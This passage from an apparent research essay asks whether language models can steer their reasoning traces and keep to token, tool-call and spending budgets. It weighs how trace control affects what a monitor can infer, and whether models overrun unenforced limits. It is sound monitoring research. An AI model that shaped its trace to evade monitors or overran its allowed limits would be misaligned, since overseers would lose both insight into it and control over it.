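*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* treats poor compliance as a sign that models become harder to control as they become more intelligent. *ReasonIF* argues that users should be able to direct how a model reasons, partly because a trace in a requested format is easier to audit.

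Both readings can hold, because a trace that nobody can steer is inconvenient for the user but may still be informative to a monitor. They need different evidence, though. The claim about obedience requires only that users asked for something and didn't get it, and the scores measure this directly. The reassuring claim requires that the model *couldn't* have complied. Low scores support that only if the test brought out what the model can do, and the fine-tuning and first-token results suggest that it didn't do this fully. The case for reassurance is therefore weaker than it looked in March 2026, although 8.8 percent is still a low score.

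More control over a trace doesn't necessarily make it less informative either. Van Deventer and colleagues compared controllability with how well a monitor could infer facts about a model's behavior from its trace. On physics questions, the monitor was better at identifying the theorems a model used when the model was good at adding text or changing style, and worse when the model was good at leaving things out. Other tests gave weak or mixed results, and several had scores bunched near the top or bottom of the scale. None of them involved a model deliberately trying to mislead.

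Length is an awkward case because users have an ordinary reason to want control over it. An enforced cap avoids the conflict because it limits cost without requiring the model to control its trace, but training for length control doesn't avoid it. OpenAI has committed to not applying optimization pressure directly to the reasoning traces of its frontier models, and a penalty on thinking tokens is a kind of pressure on the trace, although it applies to the trace's length and not its content.

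It is uncertain whether such training would improve other kinds of control. Learning to vary its reasoning depth may also have made GPT-5.1 better at controlling its trace in other ways, but this hypothesis is untested. The fine-tuning results suggest otherwise, since compliance with word limits fell while compliance with most other instructions rose. Van Deventer and colleagues' correlations also suggest that different kinds of control can develop separately.

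Running CoT-Control on L1 and DeepScaleR would test this directly. The comparison would have to use traces of similar length, because shorter traces have fewer chances to break a rule, and that alone could give L1 a higher score.

Length training could also weaken monitoring without making the model better at controlling content. L1's shorter responses contained fewer signs of self-correction, so they give a monitor less evidence of where the model revised its reasoning, even if everything in the trace is accurate.

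### Limits on tool calls, money and actions

A model's failure to stay within 1,000 thinking tokens is weak evidence that it would also exceed a limit of five searches or a budget of $50. Searches and payments are separate events that software can count and report to the model, so the model doesn't have to estimate them. The model also requests them outside its reasoning trace, and models follow instructions about their answers much better than instructions about their traces. If tool calls resemble answers in this respect, models are better at keeping to limits on searches and spending than their token overruns suggest.

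Success with tokens doesn't transfer automatically either. Nothing in L1's training, for instance, involved declining a useful action because the allowance had run out.

No published study seems to have tested whether the same frontier model obeys both a stated token budget and a stated limit on tool calls, money or actions when nothing enforces either one. Lamb and colleagues come closest, having tested small agents with budgets for tokens, tool calls and steps. Some of the untrained agents' failures probably reflect limited skill, since an agent that can't do a task can't do it within a budget. The researchers also trained a separate version of the model for each resource, so the gains from training don't show that learning to obey one kind of limit helps a model obey another.

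Some studies also compare token budgets with other kinds of limits but measure planning or forecasting rather than compliance. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models six problems at once with a shared budget of either 20 or 80 percent of what the model normally used. The budget counted output tokens in one setting and tool actions in the other. Software enforced both limits, so the study measured how well the models divided the budget among the problems.

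In all 72 comparisons, the best possible division of the budget among the problems would have matched or beaten what the model achieved. That division was calculated afterward from repeated runs of each problem on its own, so part of the gap reflects hindsight. With the smaller budgets, models most often missed solvable problems because they had spent the budget on others, while with the larger ones they more often stopped after partial progress.

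The gap was proportionally smaller for tool actions than for tokens in 27 of 36 comparisons. The agents in the action setting also had tools and a running balance, so the smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that models plan better with actions.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, had five models forecast how much more of a resource they would need to finish a task, giving a range each time. The budget was in tokens for three tasks and in money, time and storage space for a simulated warehouse. The table shows how often the true amount fell within the range, in percent, for cases where the task could succeed:

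| Model | Software problems (tokens) | Search questions (tokens) | Box-pushing puzzle (tokens) | Warehouse (money, time, space) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.3 | 23.1 | 46.4 | 35.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 | 36.5 | 45.1 | 17.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2 | 20.7 | 8.8 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 44.3 | 21.4 | 36.0 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.5 | 0.0 | 10.8 | 17.3 |

Gemini was the best forecaster on the warehouse task and the worst on the puzzle. But the ranking also changed among the three token tasks, so the type of task may matter as much as the type of budget. For every model on every task, most of the forecasts that missed were too low.

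Training improved the forecasts, but small models that learned to forecast tokens on one task kept only 17 to 36 percent of their score on another token task. Since the skill transfers poorly even when the unit stays the same, there is little reason to expect it to transfer from tokens to dollars.

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.8 searches with a budget of 30 and 14.2 with a budget of 100. This resembles R1's results with token budgets, but both search budgets were well above the number of searches the model usually made, so neither limited it. The result therefore doesn't show that the agent would exceed a smaller budget, only that it didn't use a larger one.

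A model can also stay within a limit but use its allowance poorly. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) let GPT-5.5 decide when to search the web while describing people, places and other entities. It searched in 32 percent of cases and scored 0.85, the same as with no searches. Searching in the right 39 percent of cases would have raised the score to 0.94, although choosing those cases required knowing the results. When Wu and colleagues limited the number of calls, models had trouble saving them for the cases where they would help most.

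A fair test of the inference would give one model the same tasks under two limits, one on thinking tokens and one on tool calls, each set to half of what the model usually uses. The model would see a running count of both, and nothing would stop it at the limit. If it overran only the token limit, the cause would probably be how it controls its reasoning trace. If it overran both, mostly on tasks where going further improved the result, that would be much better evidence that it prioritizes finishing the task over staying within its limits.
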